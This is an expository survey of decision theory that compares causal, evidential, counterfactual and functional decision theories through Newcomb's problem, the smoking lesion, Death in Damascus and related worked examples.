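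An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system. To model an intervention that makes someone smoke, we delete the equation for smoking and write "yes" wherever smoking appears in the other equations. Deleting the equation removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The equation for the lesion doesn't mention smoking, so the intervention doesn't change whether the person has the lesion.

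Sjölander can then define both theories in the same notation. Write E(U given A = a) for the average utility of people who actually do a, and E(U(a)) for the average utility there would be if an intervention made everyone do a. Let m be the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. The definitions are:

Evidential decision theory: do the act a for which E(U given A = a), according to m, is highest.

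Causal decision theory: do the act a for which E(U(a)), according to m, is highest.

In the earlier population of 1,600, half have the lesion. Those who actually smoke average −70, and those who abstain average −20. If an intervention made everyone smoke, half would still have the lesion, and the average would be 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40. If it made everyone abstain, the average would be −50. An evidential agent with an accurate model of this population abstains, and a causal agent smokes.

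Both definitions use population averages, and Sjölander points out that a person might care more about her own case. If most people enjoy smoking and you hate it, the best act on average isn't the best act for you. Sjölander proposes a third theory, under which you maximize the utility you expect an act to bring you in particular. Sjölander also proposes a way to measure how well a population would do under each theory.

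The same operation leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which argues for a rival to causal decision theory, describes intervening on the choice as severing its correlation with the predisposition the predictor relied on. The intervention leaves everything that isn't causally downstream of the choice unchanged, including the contents of the opaque box.

Real agents are often unsure which graph is right. In Stern's version, a dependency hypothesis is a graph together with a set of chances. You work out the value of intervening under each hypothesis, then average these values using your unconditional credences in the hypotheses. Stern argues that the order matters, because if you first merged the hypotheses into a single set of credences and then conditioned on your intervention, a correlation you don't control would come back in. Suppose you are evenly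 split between two hypotheses, and on both of them your act has no influence on whether you have a certain gene. The chances of the act and the gene are 0.2 and 0.4 on the first hypothesis, and 0.8 and 0.6 on the second. The act and the gene are independent on each hypothesis, but doing the act is evidence for the second, so it raises your credence in the gene from 0.5 to 0.56. Stern makes this objection to a formula proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

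### Does anyone really intervene?

An obvious objection to the graphical theory is that nobody randomizes your decision whether to smoke. In a clinical trial, an experimenter assigns people to treatments at random, which disconnects the treatment from their genes. But if you have the lesion, it still influences you while you deliberate about smoking. Stern accepts that the causal facts alone don't yield the causalist's advice. We also need to assume that someone making a genuine choice must see herself as intervening.

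The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 1996 that an agent should pretend that her act is free of causal influence, even if it isn't. This gives the answers causalists want, but a one-boxer will ask what justifies the pretense. The predictor succeeds because she can detect causes of people's choices, and the causalist proposes to ignore those same causes.

Joyce instead distinguishes deciding from acting. He argues that in the case of the twins, your decision screens off your act from your twin's. That may be right, but you and your twin also share the causes of your decisions, so the objector can ask the same question about the decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also separates the decision from its execution in a graph of Newcomb's problem, and argues that on this graph causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Drawing a graph makes the assumptions explicit, but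 we still need a reason to choose those assumptions over others.

I think the causalist's best reply is that deleting the equation was never meant to describe how you came to act.

A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works compares what would happen to a patient with and without it, holding the patient's condition fixed. This comparison makes sense even though the condition is her reason for prescribing the drug. In the same way, you can compare what smoking and abstaining would each lead to, holding your genes fixed, without pretending that your genes don't affect your choice. This doesn't answer Price, who asks why a chooser should care about this comparison when a different one would reliably make her richer.

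### Death in Damascus

Causalists ignore the evidence an act would provide about things outside their influence, but they still need credences about those things, and these credences can change as they deliberate. Philosophers call this decision dependence. It causes little trouble in Newcomb's problem, because causalists value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing whichever option they are inclined to choose.

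The man with an appointment with Death is worse off. In Gallow's numerical version, Death tends to guess Damascus. The probability that Death is waiting for the man is 90 percent if he goes to Damascus and 60 percent if he goes to Aleppo. Living is worth 10 and dying 0.

Let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is in Damascus is then 0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.4 × a, or 0.9 − 0.5a. He survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, and the other way round, so

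U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.5a) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.5a) = 1 + 5a

If he is sure that he will go to Damascus, Aleppo is better by 9 to 1, and if he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus is better by 6 to 4. The two are equal when a, his probability of going to Aleppo, is 0.8. So he can't simply follow causal decision theory's advice, because it changes once he is confident enough that he will follow it. An evidentialist avoids this problem because she compares the value of each city on the assumption that she goes there. Aleppo is then worth 4 and Damascus 1, so she chooses Aleppo.

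One causalist response is to adapt Jeffrey's idea of ratification, so that an option passes if it has the highest U on the assumption that you take it. Neither city passes. But suppose that Death has no favorite city, and that the man can toss a coin which Death can't predict. Once he has decided to toss it, each city is equally likely to be safe, so he has no reason to prefer going straight to either one, and tossing the coin passes. This helps only if he has such a coin, which the story doesn't guarantee.

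Another response is to let the man deliberate until his leaning stops changing. While a is below 0.8, Aleppo looks better and he leans further towards it, and when a is above 0.8, Damascus looks better and he leans back. He stops at 0.8, where each city is worth 5. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius both think that rational deliberation can end in this kind of balance. But the man still has to go somewhere, and if he goes to Aleppo he will then think that Damascus would have been better. Arntzenius counts this regret against the man's choice and Joyce doesn't. Ahmed and another critic, Ralph Wedgwood, object that deliberation is supposed to settle on an option. Melissa Fusco has since used decision dependence to defend causal decision theory against Ahmed's bets in a deterministic world.

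The same process gives a less comfortable result for Egan's psychopath button. Pressing looks good to Paul at first. As he leans towards it, he becomes more worried that he is a psychopath, until pressing and not pressing look equally good. If a tie permits either option, he may press, but most people think he shouldn't.

Gallow revises the theory instead. When there are two options, you ask how much better or worse each would be than the other, assuming you choose it. If the man goes to Aleppo, he should expect to do 2 worse than he would have done in Damascus (4 against 6). If he goes to Damascus, he should expect to do 8 worse than he would have done in Aleppo (1 against 9). So he should go to Aleppo, and his leanings no longer matter. Paul should not press the button, because if he presses it he should expect to have made things much worse, while if he doesn't he should expect to have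 missed only a modest improvement. You should still take both boxes, since taking both gets you $1,000 more whichever act you assume.

Gallow accepts that in some unusual cases with more options, this rule favors an act that does less good than some alternative, however the world turns out. Two-boxers usually argue that you should never choose such an act. The philosophers Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argue more generally that solutions to unstable problems like the man's are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

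## The case for counterfactual dependence

Stalnaker's version of causal decision theory evaluates each act by what would happen if you did it, and barely mentions causes. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that the theory should have kept this form. On Hedden's view, you should judge an act by the outcomes that would probably obtain if you did it, whether or not the act would cause them. Hedden thinks this rule differs from causal decision theory and improves on it.

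The two rules usually agree, because when an act causes something good, the good thing usually wouldn't have happened without it. They can disagree when an act causes something that would have happened anyway, and when the act is itself one of the things you want.

### A rock and a walk

Suppose that someone else's rock is about to smash the window, that a broken window is worth 10 to you, and that the effort of throwing your own rock is worth −1. You shouldn't throw, because the window will break whatever you do, and you would end up with 9 if you threw and 10 if you didn't.

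Suppose you judged each act by the value of what it causes. If you threw, your rock would deflect the other rock and cause the window to break, which is worth 10, minus 1 for the effort. If you stood still, you would cause nothing you care about. By this standard you should throw, which is silly.

Hedden grants that every existing version of causal decision theory gives the right answer here. He objects that causalists aren't entitled to that answer, because they describe their theory as judging acts by how likely they are to cause good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this as a correction to that description, and describes the guiding idea as favoring options that would have good outcomes if you took them.

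Gallow replies that Hedden has picked the wrong causal relation. Token causation matters to responsibility. If you throw, you are to blame for the broken window and ought to pay for it. But control is what matters when you are deciding, and you control only what you influence.

Hitchcock had given much the same answer in 2013, arguing that causal decision theory relies on what Lewis called causal dependence. One event causally depends on another, separate event if it would be more likely to happen if the other event happened than if it didn't. The window has the same chance of breaking whether or not you throw, so its breaking doesn't causally depend on your throw. Gallow admits that the founders sometimes wrote carelessly. Lewis, for example, opened his main paper on the subject by talking about what will "tend to cause good results". But they wrote far more often about influence and control,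 at a time when philosophers hadn't yet carefully distinguished these from token causation.

In Hedden's other example, you have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. You care only about whether you walk and whether dessert is cake or jello. Someone has already made the dessert, so your choice won't affect it. What you want is the walk itself, which is not an effect of walking, so if you counted only the effects of your acts, you would have no reason to walk. A counterfactual rule counts the walk, because it is trivially true that if you walked, you would be walking.

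Gallow uses numbers to show that Lewis's formula counts this too. Walking and getting cake is worth 4, getting only one of the two is worth 2, and sitting at home with jello is worth 0. You think cake and jello are equally likely.

Walk: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

Stay: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The formula multiplies your credence in each dependency hypothesis by the value of the act and the hypothesis together, so it already includes the value of the walk.

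Hedden suspects a deeper problem. If a dependency hypothesis covers everything that doesn't depend causally on your act, it might have to include the act itself, since no act causes itself. A hypothesis on which you walk would then be inconsistent with staying at home, so the formula couldn't give staying a value. Gallow answers that neither Lewis nor Skyrms described the hypotheses that way. Lewis took them to state how the things you care about depend on what you do, and Skyrms took them to state the factors outside your influence, which don't include what you do.

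I think Gallow is right about the existing theories. Hedden's preferred formula is Stalnaker's, and his only stated objection to Joyce is that Joyce calls himself a causal decision theorist. Hedden's one remaining real disagreement with Lewis is that he doubts there is a fact about the chances when there is no fact about which outcome an act would have. But Joyce had already raised that doubt, and Lewis had felt it.

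Still, the dispute shows how much causal decision theory relies on counterfactuals. Lewis and Joyce chose the word "causal" partly to avoid disputes among people who analyze influence differently, but both analyze it by asking what would have happened if you had acted otherwise. So causalists have to say how to answer that question.

### What if you had taken one box?

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem never makes a mistake, and that you have just taken both boxes and found $1,000. What would have happened if you had taken only one? Many of us can hear both of these answers as true:

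- If you had taken one box, she would have predicted that, and you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, she would still have predicted two, and you would have got nothing.

The answer that you would have got the million is a backtracking counterfactual, because it works back from a different choice to a different prediction. On the standard reading, you would have got nothing, because the prediction stays the same and only your choice and its effects change.

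Stalnaker's formula works with either reading. On the backtracking reading, you are certain that you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so you should take one box. On the standard reading, taking both is worth $1,000 more, as before. One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore agree that you should do whatever would turn out best. The philosopher Terry Horgan used the backtracking reading to support one-boxing in 1981.

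Everyday English allows both readings. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) borrows an example from Frank Jackson. I am standing at a tenth-floor window above concrete, and I have no wish to die. I can truly say that if I had jumped, I would have been killed. In a different conversation, I can truly say that if I had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net. But I can't say both at once, because together they imply that I would have been killed by jumping into a net. Which reading we use depends on the conversation, so we can't learn how to deliberate just by studying how people talk.

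Perhaps we should reject backtracking because it leads to terrible decisions. A person at a cliff who never jumps without a parachute could reason that if they jumped, they would be wearing one, so jumping is safe. Likewise, I could conclude that jumping from the window is safe because if I jumped, there would be a net.

A one-boxer can reply that the window is a special case. I would jump only if there were a net, because I normally look before I jump. But if this argument persuades me to jump without looking, I break the pattern it relies on. Someone who takes one box because "the million would be there" still follows the pattern in Newcomb's problem, and usually gets the million. Price and Liu saw the same difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoker who quits to avoid cancer. So the window shows only that you shouldn't rely on a correlation that your own reasoning would destroy.

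Perhaps we should use the standard reading because it respects causation. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reports the familiar complaint that taking one box "in no way brings it about" that the million is there. Gallow uses this idea to define a causal counterfactual as one that holds fixed everything except your choice and what it influences. This guarantees two-boxing, but we now need to know what you influence before we can tell which counterfactuals are true. We can then ask again, with Price, why an agent should care about influence, so defined, when another pattern would make her richer. Hedden can't easily use this defense, because he denies that the standard counterfactuals should be called causal.

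Dorr takes a more modest approach. A two-boxer naturally says that, whatever is in the opaque box, she would get $1,000 more by taking both. Dorr finds this a compelling explanation of why she should take both, and he thinks it also supports the right choices in the medical cases. He sees no need to derive it from a theory of causation, since nobody has worked out exactly how causation and counterfactuals are related. This won't persuade Horgan, who can hear a different counterfactual as true, but it gives Hedden a way to defend the standard reading on its own merits.

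### Determinism and the blink

Even if we settle on the standard reading, we still have to say how you would have come to act differently. In the blog post *Why would you do that?*, a convinced two-boxer describes a worry of this kind, about how to spell out the supposition that you make a given choice.

The problem is hardest if the world is deterministic. In that case, the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago together fix everything you do. Dorr asks what would have happened if you had blinked one more time than you did while reading a sentence. Three principles look plausible:

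- **Past.** The distant past would have been exactly the same.
- **Laws.** The actual laws of nature would still have been true.
- **Closure.** Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

But given determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink that extra time. So the three principles imply that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked.

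Dorr points out that we can make sense of what would happen to dominoes even if they obey deterministic laws. Given a full description of how a set of dominoes stands, we can work out which of them would ring a bell if they fell, whether or not the laws are deterministic. This counts against defending the previous conclusion by saying that talk about what would have happened makes no sense in a deterministic world.

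Rejecting Closure looks no better, because the argument requires only a restricted version of it, which covers possible acts and a finite number of premises. The general principle might fail in odd cases, such as suppositions that couldn't possibly be true, but the restricted version excludes these.

That leaves Past and Laws. *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (McNamara 2024) gives the standard view that if anything about the present were different, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different.

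This is awkward for anyone who wants counterfactuals to show what we influence. We don't seem to influence the distant past or the laws of nature, yet one or the other would have been different if you had blinked. Hedden's third case turns this into a bet. Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, respond to such cases by distinguishing counterfactuals relevant to deliberation from those that aren't.

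### Lewis's small miracles

Lewis held the past fixed rather than the laws. On his account, if you had blinked, history would have been exactly as it was until a few seconds beforehand. Then there would have been a "small miracle", probably in your head, where a few neurons would have fired when the actual laws required them not to. After that, everything would have followed the actual laws again, and you would have blinked.

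Lewis used "miracle" for an event in the imagined world that violates the laws of the actual world. He didn't think that you could break a law of nature, or that anything violates the laws of its own world. The event is consistent with the laws of the imagined world because they don't include all of the actual laws.

The main argument for this view is that we constantly hold the past fixed when we think about what would have happened. For example, we might say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, or that if I had been honest at the interview, my colleagues would know that my last employer fired me. These judgments make sense only if we assume that John would still have remembered breakfast on the earlier days and that I would still have been fired.

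Lewis doubted that we could keep so much of the past while also keeping the laws. Suppose we want to know what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed a certain button. If the laws are deterministic and nothing violates them, the world in which he presses it must have differed from ours at every earlier time. Small differences tend to grow into large ones, so Lewis saw no guarantee that such a world would resemble ours before Nixon reached for the button.

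### A slightly different past

Dorr holds the laws fixed but not the exact past. He thinks that if you had blinked, the world's particles would always have been in very slightly different positions, and nobody could have noticed the difference until just before the blink. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer also hold fixed only the large-scale features of the past.

Dorr agrees with Lewis that small differences grow, but thinks this helps his own view. Our best deterministic theories are continuous, which means that for any finite length of time t and any margin of difference ε, any world that starts close enough to ours stays within ε of it until t.

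In a toy version, the difference between two worlds grows tenfold every minute, and we can notice it only when it reaches 1 unit. If the worlds start 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ units apart, then after 990 minutes the difference is still only a ten-billionth of a unit. Ten minutes later it is 1, so the two histories look identical for more than sixteen hours and then suddenly become noticeably different.

That shows that worlds can diverge late, but we also need one that ends with a blink. The growth of small differences helps, because it spreads the nearby worlds over a wide range of outcomes. Dorr gives the example of a roulette wheel. For each number, there should be law-abiding worlds that stay very close to ours until someone spins the wheel and in which the ball lands on that number. Neurons also behave like random devices when we describe them at a larger scale, so there should likewise be nearby worlds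 in which you blink and others in which you don't.

Dorr relies here on an unproved mathematical conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that once you know the large-scale state of the world now, learning about its large-scale past barely helps you predict its large-scale future. He defends it by pointing to the success of the equations that physicists derive with its help.

Dorr's view has more trouble with sudden events in the sky. Suppose that everyone in the presidential line of succession was in Washington yesterday afternoon. It seems that if a big comet had hit the city, the United States would have had no president. But every big comet was so far away that, for one to arrive yesterday without violating the laws, its path would have had to be different for weeks or years, and astronomers would presumably have seen it coming. Dorr suggests that we can hold the history of the Earth fixed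 and imagine a string of coincidences that kept the astronomers from noticing. Otherwise, he says, we may have to accept that our first judgment was wrong. Neither option is very attractive, although cases like this are rare.

### Frank's career

Dorr's main argument against miracles is about a philosopher of physics called Frank. Frank has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, L, which is in fact true. He is debating Nancy, who thinks that L has isolated exceptions. There is no glass of water on his lectern.

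On Lewis's view, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, a small miracle would have occurred and L would have been false. This implies that Frank would have spent his whole career on a mistake if someone had given him a glass of water, which is very hard to believe.

Dorr's own view has a similar consequence, though it is harder to find. Suppose Lavinia has spent her career defending the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass on her lectern during this debate. Dorr must say that if someone had put one there, she would have spent her career on a mistake. But this isn't so strange, because Lavinia chose to stake her career on where people put glasses. A physical description of the early universe that settled whether the glass would be there would be far too long for anyone to understand, let alone defend. The laws, by contrast, are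 probably simple enough for people to have opinions about them and to care whether they are right.

The difference matters for decisions too. Suppose that Frank is certain of L and thinks that the past would have been the same whatever he did. He values not having wasted his career at 100. He also has a habit of buying lottery tickets, which we can treat as a pure loss of 10. On Lewis's view, L would be true if Frank did what he is in fact going to do, and false if he did anything else. If he is 90 percent sure that he will buy the tickets, Stalnaker's formula gives:

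Buy: 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

Don't buy: 0.1 × 100 = 10

So he should buy them, because he expects to. If he were 90 percent sure that he wouldn't, buying would be worth 0 and not buying would be worth 90. He can also avoid regretting any foolish thing he has done by telling himself that if he hadn't done it, his career would have been a waste.

Nancy is worse off. Suppose Frank convinces her that L is true, and she wishes it weren't. She should then prefer whichever act she is less confident she will do. As soon as she leans toward one act, the other looks better, so she is stuck until she does the one she didn't expect to do.

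These results depend on using Lewis's counterfactuals directly in the formula. A causalist could instead stipulate that the laws stay fixed because Frank doesn't influence them, which would save Frank his money. But this causalist would no longer be relying only on what would be true if Frank acted differently. Frank's case is therefore a problem for combining a purely counterfactual decision theory with miracles, and Dorr concludes that we should keep the decision theory and drop the miracles.

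### Do you influence the past?

Dorr says that even if the distant past would have been different had you blinked, blinking would not have affected it, and that Lewis is in no position to object.

Suppose Dorr was in his kitchen until one o'clock yesterday. If he had started driving to Princeton at noon, and history had been exactly the same until then, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car. To avoid this, Lewis has to let the last few minutes before noon be different, so that Dorr has time to walk to the car. Where Dorr was at 11:59 then depends counterfactually on what he did at noon. But nobody thinks that driving off at noon would have caused him to leave the kitchen earlier. So Lewis too must accept that an earlier event can depend counterfactually on a later one without being caused by it.

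Albert and Loewer are more willing to talk about influence. On their view, the counterfactuals that matter for decisions show what we control, and they show that we have some influence over the microscopic past. We never notice this influence because it does not extend to the past's large-scale features.

Gallow agrees with them that influence and causal counterfactuals go together. If someone convinced him that the laws would have been different had you acted otherwise, he would conclude that you influence the laws. But in *Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, he develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

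Taking both boxes is still the right choice in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, whether you prefer Lewis's miracles or Dorr's slightly different past. Gallow calls Dorr, Albert and Loewer "backtrackers", but on their views the past would have differed only microscopically if you had chosen differently. The prediction and whether there is a million dollars in a box are large-scale facts, so they would have been the same.

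### The collapse lemma

An agent who isn't sure which counterfactuals are true has to decide how confident to be in each one, and her confidence can change when she learns what she has done.

Andy Egan, who devised the psychopath button, gives another example of why this matters. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator called Alfred, and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and also ruins their aim. She currently thinks she probably won't shoot and probably doesn't have the lesion.

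Suppose Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.1. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 if she shoots and 0.1 if she doesn't, so her overall credence that she has it is 0.18. People with the lesion always miss and everyone else always hits, so her credence in "if I shot, I would hit" is 0.82. Hitting Alfred is worth 10, missing him −10, and not shooting 0. Shooting is therefore worth 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 10 = 6.4, and she should shoot.

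But if she does shoot, she will learn something about herself that lowers her credence in "if I shot, I would hit" to 0.1, and shooting will seem to have been worth −8. Egan thinks she should take this into account in advance, and so shouldn't shoot. He proposes using her credence in the counterfactual on the assumption that she does the act. This fits Jeffrey's remark that you should choose for the person you expect to be once you have chosen.

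Egan wants to keep two-boxing as well. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows why this is difficult. She draws on a result that Gibbard and Harper had proved in their original paper, and which few people had noticed. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(if you did A, S would obtain, given A) = P(A, and if you did A, S would obtain) ÷ P(A)

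Now look at the worlds in which you do A. If it is true there that S would obtain if you did A, then S does obtain. And if S obtains there, it is true that S would obtain if you did A. So among these worlds, the counterfactual is true exactly when S is. We can replace the top of the fraction with P(A and S), and the result is

P(A and S) ÷ P(A) = P(S given A)

Jeffrey used this probability in evidential decision theory. If you use it for every act, as Egan proposes, you will always choose as an evidentialist would.

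You can see this in Newcomb's problem without any backtracking. Suppose you are undecided and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. On the standard reading, your credence in "if I took one box, the million would be there" is 0.5. If you assume that you take one box, it rises to 0.99, because the million is then probably already there. If you assume that you take both, your credence in "if I took both, the million would be there" is 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as in the evidential calculation.

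### What the lemma assumes

The lemma assumes that the agent's credences obey the rules of probability. To apply it to her future opinions, we must also assume that she will know what she has done and will update in the usual way, by adopting her old credences conditional on the act.

The other assumptions are about counterfactuals. One, which hardly anyone disputes, is that if you do A, and S would obtain if you did A, then S obtains. Gibbard and Harper also assumed that for any act A and any state S, either S would obtain if you did A or S would fail to obtain if you did A. Fusco points out that the proof needs only the weaker assumption that whenever you do A and S obtains, S would obtain if you did A.

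Some philosophers reject even that. They may say that if you toss a fair coin and it lands heads, it still wasn't true that it *would* land heads if you tossed it. Lewis had a related worry, so he replaced definite outcomes with definite chances. Fusco shows that this doesn't prevent the collapse. Assuming you do A, your credence that A would produce certain chances is your credence that those are the chances. If you average the chances of S using these credences, you get P(S given A) again.

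The lemma threatens Egan's middle position, on which Mary doesn't shoot and you still take both boxes, and it challenges causalists who find Egan's argument persuasive. It doesn't refute causal decision theory as Gibbard, Harper and Lewis stated it, since they used the agent's credences before she updates on her act. But we usually think that later, better informed credences are a better guide than earlier ones. If that is true of counterfactuals about our own acts, causalists seem to have no principled reason to stop short of evidential decision theory.

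A causalist can answer that Egan's proposal amounts to evidential decision theory, which she already rejected when she decided to take both boxes. That answer is consistent, but she still has to explain why Mary should rely on a credence that Mary expects to abandon as soon as she pulls the trigger.

Fusco questions the updating rule instead. Suppose you learn that it might rain. Your credence in rain should now be above zero. But if it was zero before, ordinary updating by conditioning can't raise it, so accepting a "might" claim can't be ordinary updating on a fact. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances work in a similar way, and that a special rule applies when you act, under which your credence in S after doing A should be the chance you had expected A to give S.

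She offers this as a start rather than a full defense, and the rule would need some restriction. The million is either already in the box or not, so before you choose, you expect its chance to be 0.5 whichever option you take. If you applied the rule after taking one box, you would still be only 50 percent confident that the million was there, although 99 percent of people who take one box find it.

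Another way to avoid the lemma's conclusion is to change how the acts are compared. The lemma applies only when you suppose the same act that you have updated on. Gallow's rule for two options, which he proposed for Death in Damascus, compares both acts on the assumption that you do one of them. If you assume that you take one box, you are confident that the million is there, but you are just as confident that it would still be there if you took both, so the rule still recommends taking both.

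## The case for choosing as a shared computation

Evidentialists and causalists both compare acts, such as taking one box and taking two. Some theorists think you should instead compare the conclusions your reasoning could reach. If your twin reasons exactly as you do, these theorists see little sense in asking what would happen if your reasoning ended differently and hers didn't. The case for this view starts with the older question of whether a deterministic machine can choose anything.

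### Choice machines

In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argues that free choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. He gave a shorter version in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). Suppose a computer program simulates a small world with a creature in it and fixes everything that will happen there. The creature works out that it would get some fruit if it moved right and fall off a cliff if it moved left, so it moves right. Drescher counts this as a choice. The move was settled in advance, but so is the sum of a list of numbers, and working out that sum is still addition. A creature that stopped deliberating because everything was already settled would get less of what it wanted.

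The creature never moves left, but it has to consider what would happen if it did. Drescher calls this link between a possible act and what would then be true the "would be-if", or subjunctive, relation. He doubts that existing accounts of counterfactuals, such as Lewis's, are the right ones for making choices, and he uses examples to work out what the right account would be.

In one example, the universe is deterministic, and a state of the universe has property P if the laws lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being raised a billion years later. On a whim, Drescher would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P. He only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause the past, but he has as much choice about whether the past state had P as he has about raising his hand. If he kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would miss an easy chance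 to get what he wanted. So an act can be a means to an end that it doesn't cause.

Drescher applies this to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of your surroundings and runs a simulation from it. If you take one box, the snapshot was of a state that leads to that choice. The simulation therefore showed you taking one box, and the million is there.

A two-boxer can accept Drescher's argument about raising your hand without accepting it about the box. On Dorr's view, for example, P could have been different if you had acted differently, but whether there is a million dollars in the box could not. Drescher therefore needs a reason to think that the large-scale past could have been different too. He admits that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the subjunctive relation, which the talk doesn't give.

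### Cooperation between good reasoners

Drescher also uses the relation to argue for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets $99, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, she gets $100 and the other gets nothing, so defecting always pays $1 more.

Now suppose both players reason well enough to find the correct answer, and both know this. The other player will then reach the same conclusion as you, so you can predict her choice by working out the answer yourself, just as you could predict her answer to a sum. You would get $99 if you both cooperated and $1 if you both defected, so you should cooperate.

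A causalist agrees that both players will reach the same answer, but she thinks the answer is to defect. She will say that Drescher is asking what correct reasoners would do if the correct answer were different, and she sees no reason to consider that when choosing.

If the argument works, it applies even when the person you help isn't the person who helps you, because your decision to help a stranger may mirror someone else's decision to help you. Drescher thinks this gives a self-interested person a reason to follow something like the Golden Rule, even after she has received the help. But his argument assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is. He knew of no satisfactory way to extend it to ordinary people and left the question open.

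### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, draws the connection between such reasoners on a causal graph. Suppose one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone trustworthy tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You should be 50 percent confident that each calculator will show 669,186, and also 50 percent confident, rather than 25, that both will.

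This is odd, because knowing all about a common cause usually screens off its effects from each other. Here you know everything physical about how the calculators are set up, but their displays are still correlated for you. Yudkowsky attributes this to your uncertainty about arithmetic, which inspecting the hardware can't remove unless you also do the multiplication. He therefore adds a node to the graph for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow from it to each display. The node represents your uncertainty rather than a physical cause, so someone who could see every logical consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need it.

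The next example replaces the calculators with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him and run the copy through Newcomb's problem in identical surroundings. They put the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. On Yudkowsky's graph, one node stands for the output of the computation that Andy runs, and arrows lead from it to both Andy's choice and the copy's.

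Yudkowsky then imagines a causalist called Bob, who has watched the predictor get a thousand games right. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he infers that the million is in it. But when his own turn comes, he treats his choice as if it had no causes and so no connection with the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case, and adds that if the prediction comes from an exact copy of him, Bob has to imagine one computation giving two different results.

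Bob can answer that predicting and choosing are different tasks, and that he cuts the arrow only to compare what each act would lead to. He can also avoid the contradiction by imagining a fault in his own hardware, much as Lewis imagined a small miracle in someone's brain. But he still has to explain why he should care what would happen after a fault he doesn't expect.

### Setting the output

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the idea into a general theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory, you choose as though you were setting the output of the computation you run, wherever it runs. The theory relies on logical dependence, which holds between two events when they vary together because both are outputs of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares's broader term, "subjunctive dependence", also covers ordinary causal dependence.

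In a graph of the twins' dilemma, the top node is the output of your way of reasoning. Arrows run from that node to your choice and your twin's, and from each choice to your payoff, but no arrow joins the two choices. A causalist in your place cuts the arrow into her own choice and sets that choice directly, which leaves her twin's choice as it was. A functional decision theorist sets the top node instead. She sets it to "cooperate" because both twins then cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if she set it to "defect", both would defect and she would get $1,000.

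In general, let P be the agent's credences, G her graph and x what she has observed. Let F be the node in her graph that represents the output of functional decision theory, given P, G and x. Her choice is then

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a for which E(V given do(F = a)) is highest

Here V is how good things turn out for her, E is the expected value, and do(F = a) means that she sets F to a and follows the arrows. Causal decision theory instead uses E(V given do(Act = a) and x), where Act is what her body does. Although F represents the result of the calculation she is carrying out, the formula that uses F isn't circular, because she can have a node for that result before she knows what it is.

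In Newcomb's problem, the prediction takes the place of the twin's choice. When the agent sets F, the probability of the million changes just as it did for the evidentialist, so she gets the same expected values and takes one box. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time. Even once she is sure that she is a one-boxer and that the million is probably there, she doesn't take the extra thousand, because imagining taking both boxes means imagining a different F, and then the opaque box is probably empty.

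Yudkowsky and Soares also use the graph to attack the argument from dominance. They think that imagining a different act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, when the sum is still 7336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a causalist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision procedure recommended it. In that case the predictor has made a mistake, which is possible because she sometimes does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't defend their way of supposing just by calling the causalist's incoherent. They have to show that theirs is a better guide to choice.

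### A lesion and a letter

Functional decision theory and evidential decision theory disagree about the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't run your decision procedure or depend on a model of it, so no arrow runs from the procedure's output to the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion enjoy smoking and people without it don't, and that you can't tell which preferences you have. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who enjoys it. The decision procedure that people who enjoy smoking run controls what you do only if you have the lesion. Let p be the probability that you have it. Setting the procedure's output to "smoke" then gains you p × $1,000 on average and leaves p unchanged. So a functional decision theorist smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

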